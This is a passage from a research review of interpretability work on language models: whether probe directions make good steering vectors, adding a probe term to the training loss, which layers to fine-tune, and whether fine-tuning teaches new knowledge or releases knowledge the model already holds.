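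Three other methods did no better. In a different model, Steerling-8B, changing the activations of medical concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, while changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. In Qwen, raising 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder changed no detections, and neither did raising random features, so the edit may not have worked as intended. Copying a correction into the last token's state at layer 22 had no net benefit at strength 1 and gained 11 detections at strength 5.

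Basu and colleagues' experiment is too narrow to establish their conclusion that steering of this kind may have fundamental limits. They used the same steering vector for every message, and it was only moderately aligned (a cosine of 0.50) with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages. They did not try writing the probe's prediction for each message into the model, as KAPPA does.

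### Why good probes can be poor steering vectors

Even a very accurate probe can give a poor steering vector. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is the answer signal plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the average states for the two answers differ only in the first entry. Steering along (1, −1) changes the second entry as much as the first, even though the second doesn't depend on the answer.

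Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a series of directions lying between that of a probe that corrects for noise and the plain difference between class averages. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

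For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, but a direction between them worked better than either. KAPPA also changes the hidden state along the directions of a probe, its prediction probe, which may be one reason Park and colleagues needed such large multiples.

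Sadeghi and Becker also show that a random control is necessary, because almost any steering vector can change an answer when two candidates are nearly tied. They examined factual questions that a model answered wrongly with greedy decoding but correctly in at least one of five samples. Steering towards "unknown" made 3–11% of these answers correct, and random vectors with the same side effect made 6–9% correct.

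Some probes detect that an answer is wrong without identifying a better one, and steering along their directions may not correct it. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target, writing out each step and each return to an earlier state. By the end of the written search, linear probes predicted whether the final expression would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering along the probes' directions, or along differences between averages, did not consistently improve the answers. Vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely also failed, so a poor choice of probe can't be the whole explanation. A single vector may be unable to help because each puzzle needs a different next step.

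*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports similar failures with seven ways of choosing a steering vector or training a small adapter. One adapter, trained by reinforcement learning, earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks.

Steering along a probe's direction works better when the aim is only to change the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted a model's eventual yes-or-no answer before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction towards the opposite answer changed the final answer more often than pushing it at right angles to that direction. This is evidence that the model uses something along the probe's direction. It doesn't show that steering can make answers more accurate, because the experimenter chose which way to push.

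### Adding a probe to the training loss

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can connect information to the output in ways that a fixed vector can't. On comparisons of numbers in different notations, ordinary fine-tuning had already raised the average accuracy of seven models to 91.6%. Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with a probe attached about 90% of the way through the layers, and minimised

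L = L_text + 0.02 · L_probe

where L_text is the usual loss on the written answer and L_probe is the probe's loss on which number is larger. The second term also adjusts the model's own weights, so it rewards hidden states from which a linear classifier can read the comparison.

Average accuracy rose by a further 3.22 points, to 94.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 11.1 points, while the other models gained 1.9 on average and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, lost 0.6.

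Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. Their experiment suggests that training the two together is useful, but the added loss may have taught the models to compare numbers better rather than to express comparisons they could already make. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly alter the representations to see how the written answers changed.

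### Which layers need to change?

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, fine-tuned different layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B, a model that reads images and text. The model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of shapes, words, document pages and charts. The middle group contained layers 13 to 43, and the upper group contained layers 44 to 63. They kept the output layer trainable in every version. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the written answer, then of the best probe.

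| Task | Untuned | All layers tuned | Middle layers tuned | Upper layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 / 92.8 | 92.3 / 96.6 | 93.2 / 96.4 | 68.6 / 93.1 |
| Spelling of words | 54.4 / 79.8 | 68.1 / 84.4 | 70.0 / 84.4 | 54.4 / 79.9 |
| Parts of a page | 66.5 / 92.9 | 83.4 / 92.9 | 82.9 / 93.2 | 67.7 / 93.1 |
| Charts | 63.3 / 70.5 | 66.5 / 72.2 | 66.4 / 72.1 | 63.3 / 70.3 |

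Tuning only the middle layers worked about as well as tuning all of them, with roughly half as many trainable weights. It was slightly better on two tasks in this table and slightly worse on two, although Kawasaki and colleagues write that tuning intermediate layers consistently outperforms tuning all layers. Other combinations of layers did better still, but the best one varied by task. On DocVQA, a test with open-ended questions about documents, tuning the middle and upper layers together scored 0.949, against 0.947 for all layers, and took 37% less time.

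Tuning the upper layers and the output layer barely changed the written answers. This tuning should have been enough if the model only needed to learn to output an answer already present in its later layers. However, the learning rate was very low, so longer or stronger training of the upper layers might have worked.

The initial gaps between the probe's score and the model's are probably too large, because Kawasaki and colleagues kept only questions that a smaller model from the same family had answered wrongly. The larger model probably makes some of the same errors, which would lower its own score more than the probe's.

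Tuning also made the probes more accurate on colours, shapes and spelling, so it changed what they could read from the hidden states. On parts of a page, the accuracy of the written answers rose 17 points while the probe's stayed at 92.9%. Here it seems more likely that tuning helped the model use information already in its hidden states, but the model could instead have learned the final step from visual features to the answer, as the probe had.

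### Why fine-tuning cannot separate releasing from teaching

Suppose a linear probe on the final hidden state scores 90%. If an experimenter replaced the output layer's rows for the option letters with the probe's rows and added the probe's offsets to the logits, letter scoring would also score 90%. Training only the output layer can therefore match the probe, whether the model had computed the answer or the probe had learned to compute it from simpler features. Successful fine-tuning adds no evidence about which of these is true.

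Training deeper layers makes the result harder to interpret, because the model can also learn new computations. The same ambiguity applies to the geometric relations, where steering had little effect but training on 400 labelled pairs was enough for the models to outperform their probes. Liang and colleagues therefore take that result as a sign that adaptation can reduce the gap, without claiming that training only taught the models to use information they already had.

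A better experiment would teach the model something it could not have known, then test whether it applies this to cases that depend on its earlier knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, did this with 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent. They replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned models on sentences saying that Paris's emblem in an imaginary novel is the crab, and tested whether the models would also give Munich the crab, although the training never mentioned Munich or continents.

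The model must have learned the labels from the fine-tuning, since Mehri and Schütze chose them at random. But the fine-tuning contains no information about Munich, so a model that answers "crab" must use something it learned earlier about what Munich and Paris have in common.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the hidden state at the place's name. Within each of 11 models, this accuracy correlated across relations with accuracy on the held-out cases (r = 0.87–0.92). The model's own accuracy on the original relation was a weaker predictor (0.63–0.74). The probe's correlation was still 0.70–0.82 after they controlled for the model's own accuracy, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the names appear in pretraining text.

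The tuned models' wrong answers also matched the probe's top answers more often than chance. For example, if a tuned model answered "zebra" for Munich, Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for Munich. They attributed 21.5% of all errors to the probe's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. For the untuned model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

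This is good evidence that fine-tuning builds on information that a linear probe can read. It doesn't prove that linear readability causes the improvement, because Mehri and Schütze compared existing relations without changing how readable any of them was. It also doesn't show that the model had a right answer to the new question before fine-tuning. The model already contained useful information about Munich, and fine-tuning trained it to use that information.

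The speed of learning may also indicate whether fine-tuning teaches a model a fact or brings out one it already held. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the identifiers of medical terms. For terms it had shown some knowledge of beforehand, the model stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data, but it continued to learn the others until the twentieth. A model may also learn a fact quickly because the fact is easy, so a fair comparison needs facts of similar difficulty. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for distinguishing between teaching new abilities and releasing existing ones, but its examples are toy models.
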